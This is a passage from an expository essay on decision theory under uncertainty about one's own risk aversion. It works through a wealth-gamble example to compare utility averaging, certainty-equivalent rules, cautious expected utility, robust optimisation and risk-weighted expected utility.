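The assumption that the overall preference obeys expected utility theory is easier to doubt. A person who is unsure of his own attitude to risk might want to err on the side of caution, and some ways of doing that don't fit the theory. The theorem shows that he has to use a weighted sum if he wants his overall preference to obey the theory and respect unanimity, but it doesn't give him a reason to abandon those kinds of caution.

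### Why the credences are not enough

The theorem does not involve credences, and any positive weights satisfy its conditions, so it does not determine the weights. Weights of 0.64 and 0.36 have no meaning until the units of the utility functions are fixed. Multiplying one candidate's utilities by 10,000 does not change the choices they imply, but it makes that candidate count 10,000 times as much in the sum.

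This happens by accident if the man uses the power formulas and changes the units in which he counts his money. Suppose he first counts in thousands, so that his wealth is 100. If γ = 1, accepting the gamble raises his expected utility from 4.6052 to 4.6618, a gain of 0.0567. If γ = 3, accepting lowers it by 0.0000108. The weighted total is

0.64 × 0.0567 − 0.36 × 0.0000108 = 0.0363,

so he accepts. Now suppose he counts in hundreds of thousands, so that his wealth is 1 and the gamble pays 0.7 or 1.6. Changing units only adds a constant to a logarithm, so the gain if γ = 1 is still 0.0567. But the other formula, −1/(2x²), gives values 10,000 times as large as before, and the loss if γ = 3 becomes 0.1079. The total is now

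0.64 × 0.0567 − 0.36 × 0.1079 = −0.0026,

and he refuses. Nothing has changed about his wealth, the gamble, either candidate or his credences.

| Wealth counted in | Gain from accepting if γ = 1 | Loss from accepting if γ = 3 | Weighted total | Wealth gamble | Best stake if he can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0.0567 | 0.0000108 | 0.0363 | accept | 83 |
| Hundreds of thousands | 0.0567 | 0.1079 | −0.0026 | refuse | 49 |
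| Millions | 0.0567 | 10.79 | −3.85 | refuse | 27 |

The last column covers the version in which he can risk any part of his 100. By choosing the units, he can get almost any answer between the 83 he would risk if γ = 1 and the 27 he would risk if γ = 3. When the choice of units is extreme, his credences hardly matter. If he counts in thousands, he accepts the whole gamble unless he is more than 99.9 percent sure that γ = 3. If he counts in millions, he refuses it even if he is 99 percent sure that γ = 1.

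So nobody should average raw power utilities. This mistake is easy to avoid once you know about it, but he still has to choose something to average instead.

### What would make the average meaningful

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003), Boutilier addresses this problem by going back to the basic axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which the rule's decisions are sensible. He had already noted in a 2002 paper that averaging over utility functions requires "calibration assumptions" about how the utilities of one candidate function compare with those of another.

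In the wealth gamble, such an assumption could be that ending up with 160 would be equally good for the man whichever attitude is his, and that ending up with 70 would be equally bad. If he is convinced of this, he can give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0 under both candidates. The utility of keeping 100 is then the probability of winning at which he would be indifferent between keeping 100 and a gamble that leaves him with 160 if he wins and 70 if he loses. That probability is 43.1 percent if γ = 1 and 63.1 percent if γ = 3.

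By the axioms, he can swap the sure 100 for the matching gamble under each candidate. He does not know which candidate is right, so what he has after the swap is a 64 percent chance of a gamble that he wins 43.1 percent of the time and a 36 percent chance of one that he wins 63.1 percent of the time. His overall chance of ending up with 160 is

0.64 × 0.431 + 0.36 × 0.631 = 0.503.

Keeping his 100 is therefore as good as a 50.3 percent chance of 160. The wealth gamble gives him only a 50 percent chance, so he should refuse it, though the difference is small.

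The credences are the right weights in this argument because they are probabilities in an ordinary two-stage gamble. But the argument depends on the claim that the gap between 70 and 160 matters equally under both candidates. If the gap matters just 7 percent less to him under γ = 3 than under γ = 1, he should accept.

He can't check this claim by asking himself more of the usual questions, because a man who is certain that γ = 3 makes the same choices whether the gap between 70 and 160 means a great deal to him or very little. Lists of sure amounts, divisions of savings and records of past choices can help him find the right curve, but none shows how the units of one curve compare with those of another. More evidence helps only if it moves his credences so far toward one candidate that the scale stops affecting the choice.

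The same difficulty arises in programs that learn their users' preferences. Boutilier (2002) designed one that asks questions until another question isn't worth asking. He gives every possible user utilities between 0 and 1 "for convenience", and in a footnote he tells readers who are uneasy about averaging such utilities to think of them as expected amounts of money or some other substitute. Averaging amounts of money is a different rule, with its own advantages and problems.

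### Ways to fix the scale

When there are two options and two candidate values of γ, the scale matters only because it determines how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The man can wrongly accept if γ = 3 or wrongly refuse if γ = 1. He has 36 percent credence in γ = 3 and 64 percent in γ = 1, so he should refuse if wrongly accepting is more than 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 times as bad as wrongly refusing. Each method of fixing the scale gives a value for this ratio. The table shows two versions of each of three common methods.

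| How the scale is fixed | Harm of accepting wrongly, relative to refusing wrongly | Wealth gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range from 70 to 160 | 1.91 | refuse |
| Equal range from 50 to 160 | 1.23 | accept |
| Equal marginal utility at 100 | 1.90 | refuse |
| Equal marginal utility at 95 | 1.72 | accept |
| Equal variance over the three outcomes | 1.89 | refuse |
| Equal variance over the two options | 1.00 | accept |

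The equal-range method gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1 under every candidate, as in the two-stage argument above. It is easy to use because the utilities are probabilities that a person can think about, but its answer depends on which outcomes are available. Suppose someone also offers the man an even chance of 50 or 160. Under either candidate, he would rather keep his 100 than take this new gamble, so the offer should make no difference. But it lowers the worst outcome to 50, and he now accepts the original gamble, which he refused before.

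This is because, with γ = 3, utility falls steeply when wealth is low. If the range extends down to 50, much of the total change in utility occurs between 50 and 70, so differences at higher wealth become a smaller share of the total.

He could prevent such reversals by using one range for every decision, wide enough to cover any wealth he is likely to have, such as 10 to 1,000. The ratio for the wealth gamble then drops to 0.18, and he accepts the gamble unless his credence in γ = 3 is above 85 percent. A wide range therefore favours the bolder candidate in ordinary decisions. The range also cannot include zero wealth, because both utility functions fall to minus infinity there.

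Another method is to assume that, at the man's present wealth, a little extra money is worth the same under every candidate. In the standard power formulas, this amounts to measuring wealth in multiples of what he has now, so it gives the same result as counting in hundreds of thousands. The method has some appeal because the candidates are supposed to differ in how they treat large gains and losses, and that difference hardly matters for a tiny change in wealth. The method also does not depend on which options are available.

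But present wealth changes, so the man's choice depends on when he fixes his scale. He would accept today's gamble if he had fixed it last year, when he had 95, but he refuses if he fixes it today. He could reset the scale whenever his wealth changes, but then his overall preference would shift even though neither candidate has changed, and he might abandon earlier plans. If he never resets it, he needs a reason for picking one year's wealth over another's.

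The third method rescales each candidate's utilities to have the same variance. It takes every outcome into account, so a single extreme outcome has less influence than under the equal-range method. But he has to decide what to take the variance over. If he uses the three outcomes 70, 100 and 160, weighted equally, he refuses. If he uses the expected utilities of the two options, he accepts. With only two options, this second choice makes the difference between their expected utilities the same size under every candidate, so he follows whichever candidate has more than half of his credence. It then makes no difference whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous, which defeats much of the purpose of using utilities.

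None of these scales is neutral. Equal marginal utility at a fixed and stated level of wealth seems the most reasonable for a financial decision, mainly because irrelevant options cannot change the result. The man can also skip these methods and estimate the ratio directly. He can ask himself whether accepting and turning out to be the more cautious sort of person would be about twice as bad as refusing and turning out to be bolder than he thought. He may not have a precise answer, but he may be able to say that the ratio is clearly below or clearly above 1.78.

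He can also check whether the scale affects his choice at all. Here it does only because the six scales in the table disagree when his credence in γ = 1 is 64 percent. If he were offered the wealth gamble or a sure 92.6 again and took the gamble again, that credence would rise to 76 percent, and accepting the wealth gamble would be better on all six scales. If he took the sure amount instead, his credence would fall to 39 percent, and refusing would be better on all six. So if his errors are independent, one more question would help him more than a long search for the right scale. This works less well if he can choose his stake, because the best stake then depends on the scale unless he is certain of his γ.

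### How the averaged attitude changes with wealth

Even with the scale fixed at one level of wealth, each candidate's influence on the man's overall attitude changes with his wealth. Kräussl, Lucas and Siegmann (2010) show in *Risk Aversion under Preference Uncertainty* that the risk aversion of someone who follows the average-utility rule is a weighted average of the candidates' risk aversions. Each candidate's weight is its credence multiplied by its marginal utility, the extra utility that one more unit of wealth brings under that candidate. Marginal utility falls faster with wealth under a cautious candidate than under a bold one, so the cautious candidate loses influence as wealth grows.

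The effect is easiest to see with exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−ax). Someone with this utility function makes the same choice about a gamble for fixed sums whatever his wealth, and a higher a makes him more cautious. Suppose the man's two candidates are a = 0.01 and a = 0.03, which give relative risk aversions of 1 and 3 at a wealth of 100. His credences in them are still 64 and 36 percent, and he scales the two utility functions to have equal marginal utility at that wealth. The table shows how much he would pay to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10.

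| Wealth | a = 0.01 | a = 0.03 | Average-utility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.51 |

Between a wealth of 100 and 200, marginal utility falls by 95 percent if a = 0.03 and by 63 percent if a = 0.01. At 200, the cautious candidate (a = 0.03) therefore has a weight of only 7 percent in his averaged risk aversion, although his credence in it is still 36 percent. As his wealth keeps rising, his averaged risk aversion approaches that of the least risk-averse candidate on his list. This happens even if his credence in that candidate is tiny, but it then takes more wealth.

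Under both candidates, the man's wealth makes no difference to how he treats the gamble, but it does when he averages them. He therefore has no evidence here for worrying less about a given sum as he gets richer, though doing so seems reasonable and could be seen as a point in favour of averaging. Harsanyi's condition preserves agreement about particular choices, but not about a general pattern such as wealth making no difference.

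With power utility, the same thing happens to relative risk aversion. Each candidate has a constant γ, but the average does not. Kräussl and colleagues consider an investor who gives equal credence to a low value γ_L and a high value γ_H. If W is wealth and Δ is the difference between the two values, the investor's relative risk aversion is

(γ_L × W^Δ + γ_H) / (W^Δ + 1).

At W = 1, relative risk aversion is the plain average of the two values. It falls toward γ_L as W rises above 1, and rises toward γ_H as W falls below 1. Wealth affects the investor's choices more when he is more uncertain. If the two values are 2 and 8, relative risk aversion falls quickly, from about 8.0 at W = 0.4 to 5 at W = 1 and 2.3 at W = 1.6. If they are 4 and 6, it only falls from 5.7 to 4.6 over the same range.

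If the candidate utility functions are scaled to have equal marginal utility at 100 and weighted by the man's credences, his relative risk aversion is 1.72 at his present wealth. The wealth gamble stops being worth taking at 1.67, so this is consistent with his narrow refusal. His relative risk aversion would be 2.38 if he had 50 and 1.25 if he had 200. An inheritance that doubled his wealth would therefore lead him to accept a proportionally identical gamble, an even chance of 140 or 320, even though each candidate would still rank accepting and refusing as it did before.

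Kräussl and colleagues conclude that poor investors who are unsure of their risk aversion will put a smaller share of their money in risky assets than rich investors who are equally unsure. They suggest that this could help reconcile power utility with how people actually invest. But "poor" here means having wealth below 1, and the unit is not defined in the model, so the prediction can't be tested until someone chooses one. If the unit is one dollar, nearly everybody is rich and should invest almost as if they had the lowest risk aversion they consider possible, but if it is a million dollars, most people should invest almost as if they had the highest.

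They acknowledge that the units of wealth start to matter under preference uncertainty. They say the effect looks negligible if the investor measures final wealth as a multiple of his starting wealth, because W then stays close to 1. But this works only for a single period. Over many years, his wealth drifts away from its starting value, and his willingness to take risks changes with it.

Their full model also allows for an investor who dislikes being unsure of his own preferences. Before averaging, he applies a concave function to each candidate's expected utility, which gives extra weight to candidates under which he expects to do badly. This could provide the caution that someone who rejects plain averaging wants. He still ranks options as the candidates do when they all agree, but his overall preference no longer obeys expected utility theory, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to it.

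Applying the concave function makes the problem of scales worse. In a plain average, adding a constant to one candidate's utilities changes no decision, because it adds the same amount to every option. With the concave function it can change the decision, because the function gives more weight to candidates with lower utilities. If wealth is counted in thousands, the man's utility at his present wealth is about 4.6 for γ = 1 and almost 0 for γ = 3, so γ = 3 gets the extra weight. If he adds 10 to all the utilities for γ = 3, γ = 1 gets it instead. He would therefore have to decide what counts as doing equally well under the two attitudes, as well as how much a gain under one is worth compared with a gain under the other.

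## Rules that compare certainty equivalents

The trouble with scales comes from adding up utilities, so the man can avoid it by converting each candidate's utilities into money first. If γ = 1, the wealth gamble is worth as much to him as a sure 105.8. If γ = 3, it is worth as much as a sure 90.7. Both figures are amounts of wealth, and he can average them using his credences of 64 and 36 percent:

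0.64 × 105.8 + 0.36 × 90.7 = 100.4.

Keeping his money is worth 100 under either candidate, so by the average-certainty-equivalent rule he should accept. But by the average-utility rule, he should narrowly refuse when both candidates have equal marginal utility at 100.

The units of utility no longer matter, because they don't affect certainty equivalents. The units of money don't matter either. If he counts in millions, the gamble is worth 0.1004 and his present wealth 0.1, so he still accepts. A third option can't change his choice between these two, because each option's certainty equivalent depends only on that option. Doubling every outcome doubles the certainty equivalent under each candidate, and therefore doubles the average, so if he inherits another 100 he will also accept an even chance of 140 or 320. Under the average-utility rule, doubling his wealth changed his choice.

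The rule still has to compare the candidates, and it does so in money. If he accepts and γ = 3, he has given up a sure 100 for something worth 90.7, a loss of 9.3. If he refuses and γ = 1, he has passed up 105.8 for 100, a loss of 5.8. Wrongly accepting is therefore 1.60 times as bad as wrongly refusing. Given his credences, the ratio would have to reach 1.78 before the rule favoured refusing, so it favours accepting. The ratio assumes that an extra unit of sure wealth counts the same whichever attitude he has, and his choices can't test this any more than they can test the utility scales. But the assumption is easier to accept than most of those scales, since his candidates differ only about risk and a sure sum involves none.

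### Simpler rules and the cautious rule

Many people would use a simpler method. The man could average the values of γ, which gives 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 3 = 1.72, and act as if that were his own γ. He could instead use the candidate he thinks most probable. If he wants to be safe, he could use the cautious rule, which values each option at its lowest certainty equivalent under any candidate. The last column of the table covers the version in which he can risk any part of his 100.

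| Rule | Value of the gamble | Wealth gamble | Best stake if he can choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average certainty equivalent | 100.4 | accept | 49 |
| Single average γ of 1.72 | 99.6 | refuse | 47 |
| Most probable candidate | 105.8 | accept | 83 |
| Cautious rule | 90.7 | refuse | 27 |

The two averaging rules give opposite answers about whether to take the whole gamble, but almost the same answer about how much to stake. Their certainty equivalents for the whole gamble differ by at most 1, and his present wealth happens to lie between them.

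Following the most probable candidate is hard to defend. It gives the same answer whether he is 51 or 99 percent sure that γ = 1, and it ignores how bad a mistake would be.

Averaging γ again raises the problem of choosing a scale, because there is no reason to average γ rather than another measure of risk attitude. Economists also describe risk attitudes by 1/γ, called risk tolerance, because in standard investment models the best share of wealth to hold in risky assets is proportional to it. The average of 1/γ is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.76, which corresponds to a γ of 1.32. With that γ, the gamble is worth 103.0 and he accepts it.

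When the man must choose between two risky options, using a single average γ can also reverse a ranking that both candidate values of γ support. One option can have the higher certainty equivalent under each candidate value but the lower one under the average.

| γ | 12% chance of 20, otherwise 100 | 72% chance of 50, otherwise 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4 | 89.5 |
| 1.72 | 72.4 | 70.3 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 58.7 |

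He prefers the option on the right both with γ = 1, because of the chance of 400, and with γ = 3, because he wants to avoid ending up with 20. With γ = 1.72, neither reason is strong enough and he prefers the option on the left, although he is certain that 1.72 is not his γ. This mistake can't happen with the average-certainty-equivalent rule, because an option with a higher certainty equivalent under every candidate also has a higher average.

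### Aversion to disagreement among the candidates

The average is 100.4, but the gamble may be worth only 90.7 to him. If that bothers him, he can give extra weight to the lower figure. Balter and Schweizer (2021) provide the formal theory in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*. They study a planner, such as a pension fund manager, who makes one investment decision for many people with different values of γ. The planner works out what the decision is worth to each person as a sure sum, applies a function v to each sum, and averages the results.

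If v is a straight line, the planner maximises the average certainty equivalent. If v is concave, the planner dislikes inequality among the certainty equivalents. Balter and Schweizer often use the power formula for v, with a parameter η (eta) in the place of γ. Converting the result back into money gives the value of the wealth gamble:

[0.64 × 105.8^(1−η) + 0.36 × 90.7^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)),

with logarithms taking over at η = 1. For one person, η measures second-order aversion, a dislike of spread among the candidates' certainty equivalents. An η of 0 gives the plain average of 100.4, an η of 1 gives 100.1, and an η of 3 gives 99.5. The man stops accepting at an η of about 1.4. As η grows without limit, the value falls to 90.7, which is the cautious rule.

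Balter and Schweizer prefer sums of money to utilities partly because of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a person who gets so much utility from resources that a planner who adds up utilities would give him everything. Since choices don't reveal the size of anyone's utilities, nobody could check a person's claim to be such a monster. A planner who adds up sums of money responds only to how each person feels about risk, and deliberately ignores how much each likes money.

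They also connect the family to the average-γ rule. In their model, investment returns are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of final wealth is normally distributed. Each increase of 1 in γ then lowers the certainty equivalent by the same percentage, so a planner with η = 1 chooses exactly what a person with the average γ would choose. The higher η is, the more cautious the choice. The match isn't exact for the wealth gamble, because raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the certainty equivalent by 8.0 percent, but raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by 6.9 percent. A planner using the rule with η = 1 therefore accepts the gamble, at 100.1, while one using the average-γ rule refuses it, at 99.6.

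Balter and Schweizer note that their model also fits a single person who is unsure of his own preferences, and that Desmettre and Steffensen had already used a sum of certainty equivalents for such an investor. But η is harder to interpret in this case. The people in a pension fund all exist, and some of them end up with a decision that suits them badly, whereas only one of the man's candidate attitudes is really his. He will end up with 70 or 160, and each certainty equivalent already includes his dislike of that risk. Since he can't end up with the certainty equivalents themselves, 90.7 or 105.8, it isn't obvious that he should also be cautious about the spread between them. He might still want to guard against having misjudged himself, but he would be adding a second layer of caution to the first.

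### The regress

If the man doesn't know his attitude to risk, he may not know his attitude to uncertainty about it either. He could set η equal to γ, on the grounds that someone who is cautious about money will also be cautious about uncertainty over his own preferences, but he would need to know γ to do so. With γ = 1 he would use η = 1, value the gamble at 100.1 and accept, while with γ = 3 he would use η = 3, value it at 99.5 and refuse. He could give these two results credences of 64 and 36 percent, but he would need a third attitude to combine them, and so on without end.

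In practice, the disagreement soon becomes too small to matter. The candidates' valuations of the gamble are 15.1 apart. Combining them with η = 1 and with η = 3 gives two results that are 0.56 apart. Combining those results in the same two ways gives new results about 0.0007 apart, which is less than one unit of his currency, since his wealth is in thousands. Both are about 99.9, so he refuses the gamble, and his choice at the next level can cost him almost nothing.

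Using certainty equivalents limits how much he can lose by stopping at the wrong level, because any η between 0 and 3 values the gamble between 99.5 and 100.4. The previous section's utility scales set no such limit. Certainty equivalents still don't tell him which level to stop at, and stopping at the plain average would have led him to accept the gamble.

He can also treat η as a policy he adopts for reasons rather than a hidden fact about himself, much as a planner's η is an ethical judgement about inequality. In that case he doesn't need a credence about it. If he finds no good reason for a second layer of caution, he can set η to 0.

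### Which rules violate independence

Expected utility theory includes an axiom called independence. If a person prefers A to B, they should also prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. C is equally likely in both lotteries, so it should not affect the comparison.

The average-certainty-equivalent rule violates this axiom. Suppose the man must choose between keeping 100 and taking the wealth gamble before someone tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, he gets 160 whatever he chose. If it lands tails, he gets the option he chose.

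| Plan | Certainty equivalent if γ = 1 | Certainty equivalent if γ = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 after tails | 126.5 | 119.9 | 124.1 |
| Take the gamble after tails | 130.1 | 111.6 | 123.5 |

Before the toss he plans to keep his 100, but if he could decide after seeing tails, he would take the gamble. Neither candidate produces this reversal, since with γ = 1 he takes the gamble both times and with γ = 3 he refuses it both times. The rule's recommendation changes because the possible 160 changes how much money each mistake costs. With the 160 still possible, wrongly taking the gamble costs 2.3 times as much as wrongly refusing it, instead of 1.60 times.

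This is an instance of the Nagumo–Kolmogorov–de Finetti theorem, which *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) states. The theorem gives the conditions under which a way of valuing lotteries is the certainty equivalent of a single utility function. One condition is that if two lotteries have the same value, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion produces two lotteries that also have the same value. Each candidate's certainty equivalent satisfies this condition, but an average of several usually doesn't.

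Harsanyi's theorem leads to the same conclusion. The average-certainty-equivalent rule ranks two gambles as the candidates do whenever they all give the same ranking, but it is not a weighted sum of their utilities, so it can't obey expected utility theory. The rules with second-order aversion also violate independence. The average-γ and most-probable-candidate rules obey independence because each uses a single utility function. The cautious rule obeys it in the man's case, since γ = 3 gives the lowest certainty equivalent for every gamble, but can violate it when different candidates give the lowest certainty equivalent for different gambles.

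How much this objection matters depends partly on whether the man will have to carry out plans he later wants to change. It is weaker for a single choice with no earlier coin toss.

### Cautious expected utility

Some violations of independence are very common. In an experiment Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, 80 percent of 95 people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. More than half preferred the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second. No single utility function fits both answers. Kahneman and Tversky called this attraction to sure outcomes the certainty effect.

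*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) explains the certainty effect with the cautious rule. In this theory, a person acts as if he had a set of possible utility functions and valued every lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent that any of them gives. For example, he may think an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to him, and so pay at most $3,500 for it. But $3,000 for sure is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so caution lowers the value of gambles but not of sure sums.

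Two utility functions are enough to produce Kahneman and Tversky's pattern. The paper's example uses an exponential function, −e^(−0.0002x), and a power function, x^0.8. Their certainty equivalents are as follows.

| Option | Exponential | Power | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
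| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The exponential function gives the lower value for the 80 percent chance, so the sure 3,000 ranks higher. The power function gives the lower values for both long shots, and it ranks the chance of 4,000 slightly higher. The pattern depends on this switch between functions. If every candidate is a power function, as in the man's case, the cautious rule always uses the highest γ, and he behaves like an ordinary person with that γ.

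The theory's main axiom is negative certainty independence, a weaker version of independence. If a person prefers a lottery to a sure sum, he must still prefer the mixture containing the lottery when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Losing its certainty can make the sure sum less appealing, but never more. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone who satisfies this axiom, together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money, chooses as if by the cautious rule. They also prove that anyone who follows the rule in a continuous form satisfies the axioms. However, a person may be drawn to certainty without feeling unsure about his risk attitude, so being drawn to certainty is not by itself evidence that he has several candidates.

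The average-certainty-equivalent rule violates even this weaker axiom. Under this rule, the man accepts the wealth gamble outright. But if he had only a one-in-four chance of playing it and would otherwise keep his 100, he would value the arrangement at 99.98 and turn it down. Reducing his chance of playing the gamble makes the arrangement less attractive than the sure sum, which is the opposite of the certainty effect.

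The evidence for the theory is fairly good, though incomplete. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite an experiment in which violations of expected utility fell from about 50 to 32 percent when the choices no longer included a sure option. Violations are also rarer when stakes are small, which is consistent with the theory. In the example above, the power function gives the lower certainty equivalent when all sums are below 1,000, so the pattern disappears there. But some studies found a reverse certainty effect, which the theory rules out, and nobody had tested its main axiom thoroughly when the paper appeared.

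*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) applies the rule to goods. Suppose a person is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. As a buyer she worries that it is worth only $1, and as a seller that it is worth $2, so she asks for more than she would pay. This gap, called the endowment effect, shrinks for familiar goods and when people get information about a good's value, as one would expect if it came from uncertainty, although economists usually attribute it to loss aversion. The same reasoning applies to lottery tickets and may help explain why people in earlier experiments asked high prices to sell a lottery and offered low prices to buy one.

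All of this describes how people behave. The best argument that the man should follow the cautious rule applies if he has no settled attitude to risk, in which case there is no fact for his credences of 64 and 36 percent to be right about. He would still take the gamble over any sure sum below 90.7, and any sure sum above 105.8 over the gamble, because both candidate attitudes imply those preferences. For sums between those figures, he has no preference. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences via Convex Vector* (2019) notes that a gamble need not have a unique certainty equivalent in such cases, and gives the lowest one as a possible choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if he always takes the sure sum when he can't compare it with a gamble, the only rule he can end up with is the cautious one.

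Suppose he wants to prefer a sure sum to a gamble whenever at least one candidate does. Many attitudes would satisfy that, including some that are far too timid. Curello and Sinander (2019) show in *The preference lattice* that the cautious rule is the least risk-averse of them.

The cautious rule is still very cautious for someone who has credences, because it ignores them. He would refuse the wealth gamble even if he were 99 percent sure that γ = 1. The rule's result also depends heavily on which candidates he lists. If he adds γ = 10 with a credence of 1 percent, the cautious value of the gamble drops from 90.7 to 75.6, while the average certainty equivalent falls only from 100.4 to 100.1. Anyone who uses the cautious rule should therefore have a good reason for including his most extreme candidate.

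### Worst-case optimisation

Researchers in operations research use similar rules when they know only part of a person's utility function, an approach called preference robust optimisation. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function that meets certain criteria, such as risk aversion and a preference for particular lotteries over others. They give practical ways to find the option with the best worst case across those functions. The method suits the man if he trusts a few of his answers but doubts that any value of γ describes him.

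His choice can depend on whether the worst case is measured in utility or in money. On the equal-range scale from 70 to 160, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 under both candidates. Keeping 100 has a utility of 0.431 under one and 0.631 under the other, so its worst case is 0.431, and he accepts the gamble. If he compares worst-case certainty equivalents instead, he refuses it, because the gamble's is 90.7 and that of keeping 100 is 100. On this utility scale, a sure 100 looks risky only because its utility differs between the candidates. Armbruster and Delage cover both versions, and the version in money makes more sense for uncertainty about risk attitudes.

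Wrong answers are a problem here too, because they can rule out the right candidate. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes they never occur, but describes an earlier approach by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows a limited number of inconsistent answers. If a person's preferences really vary, there may be no utility function that fits all his answers.

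Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, deal with this by treating the utility function as random and being cautious about its probabilities. In their example, Hannah chooses between two jackets. Jacket A has a utility of 0.9 in one of her moods and 0.4 in the other, and jacket B has 0.5 in both. A worst-case rule picks B. But if her past purchases show that the mood favouring A is at least 50% likely, A's average utility is at least 0.65. Hu and colleagues think A is the more reasonable choice.

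The man can do the same with certainty equivalents. If he is confident only that his credence in γ = 1 should be between 55 and 70 percent, the lowest average is 99.0, at 55 percent, and he refuses. If he can narrow the range to between 62 and 65 percent, the lowest average is 100.1, and he accepts. Unlike the cautious rule, this rule lets him use evidence about himself.

Balter and Schweizer also find the ordinary worst case unsatisfying. A planner who knows only that γ lies between two values and prepares for the worst treats everyone as having the higher value, which serves everyone else badly. They suggest minimising the largest possible regret instead, where regret is the gap between what a decision achieves and what the planner could have achieved if he had known γ. In their investment model, this means acting on the geometric mean of the two values. For 1 and 3 that is √3, or about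 1.73, which is almost the same as the man's average γ, though it uses no credences. In the all-or-nothing wealth gamble, the man's largest possible regret is 9.3 if he accepts and 5.8 if he refuses, so he refuses. If he can choose his stake, about 48 keeps the largest possible regret smallest.

### How much the credences matter

The average-certainty-equivalent rule values the gamble at exactly 100 when the man's credence in γ = 1 is about 61.5 percent. The table gives the corresponding threshold for each of the other rules.

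| Rule | Accept the wealth gamble if credence in γ = 1 is above |
|---|---|
| Most probable candidate | 50% |
| Average certainty equivalent | 61.5% |
| Second-order aversion of 1 | 63.3% |
| Single average γ | 66.4% |
| Second-order aversion of 3 | 66.8% |
| Cautious rule | never, unless he rules out γ = 3 |

His 64 percent credence in γ = 1 is only 2.5 points above the 61.5 percent threshold for the average certainty equivalent, and it is not that precise because it came from one answer and an assumed error model. If he had modeled the noise in expected utility instead of money, he would have arrived at almost exactly 61.5 percent and been nearly indifferent. If he had started with a credence of 47 percent instead of 50, he would now refuse.

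As with the utility scales, one more choice between the gamble and a sure 92.6 would settle the matter. It would move his credence either to 76 percent, where he would accept under every rule in the table except the cautious one, or to 39 percent, where he would refuse under all of them.

The threshold also matters much less if he can choose how much to risk. Under the average-certainty-equivalent rule, he should stake about 44 if his credence in γ = 1 is 55 percent, and about 53 if it is 70 percent. A small error in his credence then changes his stake by a few units, instead of determining whether he risks 30 percent of his wealth.

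## Candidates that break expected utility theory

So far, each of the man's candidates has been a utility function over wealth, but his caution may not fit any such function, however curved. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais used two pairs of options to show that this can happen.

| Option | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| B | 89% | 11% | 0 |
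| C | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| D | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak writes that most people prefer A to B and D to C. Their reasons are easy to understand. A's prize is five times as large as B's, and the chance of winning it is only one percentage point lower. D guarantees a million, while C could leave them with nothing.

No utility function fits both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of v, then preferring A to B means that 0.10v > 0.11, so v is above 1.1. Preferring D to C means that 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v is below 1.1. The cautious rule can explain the pattern by switching between utility functions. Buchak's explanation is that people care about how an option's outcomes are spread, as well as how much they want each outcome.

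### A separate function for risk

Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only with a curved utility function, although only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

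In Buchak's theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, a person has a utility function u, beliefs about probabilities, and a risk function r. If an option gives its better outcome with probability p, its value is

u(worse outcome) + r(p) × [u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome)].

The function r never falls as p rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If the man's utility equals his wealth, he then values the wealth gamble at 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 115 and accepts. With r(p) = p², he values it at 70 + 0.25 × 90 = 92.5 and refuses. The worse outcome has three times the weight of the better one in this case, so raising the 70 by 10 is worth as much to him as raising the 160 by 30.

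For options with more outcomes, the calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by r applied to the chance of doing at least that well. Option C is worth r(0.99) + r(0.10) × (v − 1). With r(p) = p², a person prefers D to C if v is below 2.99 and A to B if v is above 1.21, so any value in between fits both choices. If his utility were proportional to money, v would be 5 and he would choose C, so with this r his utility must also be somewhat curved to fit both choices.

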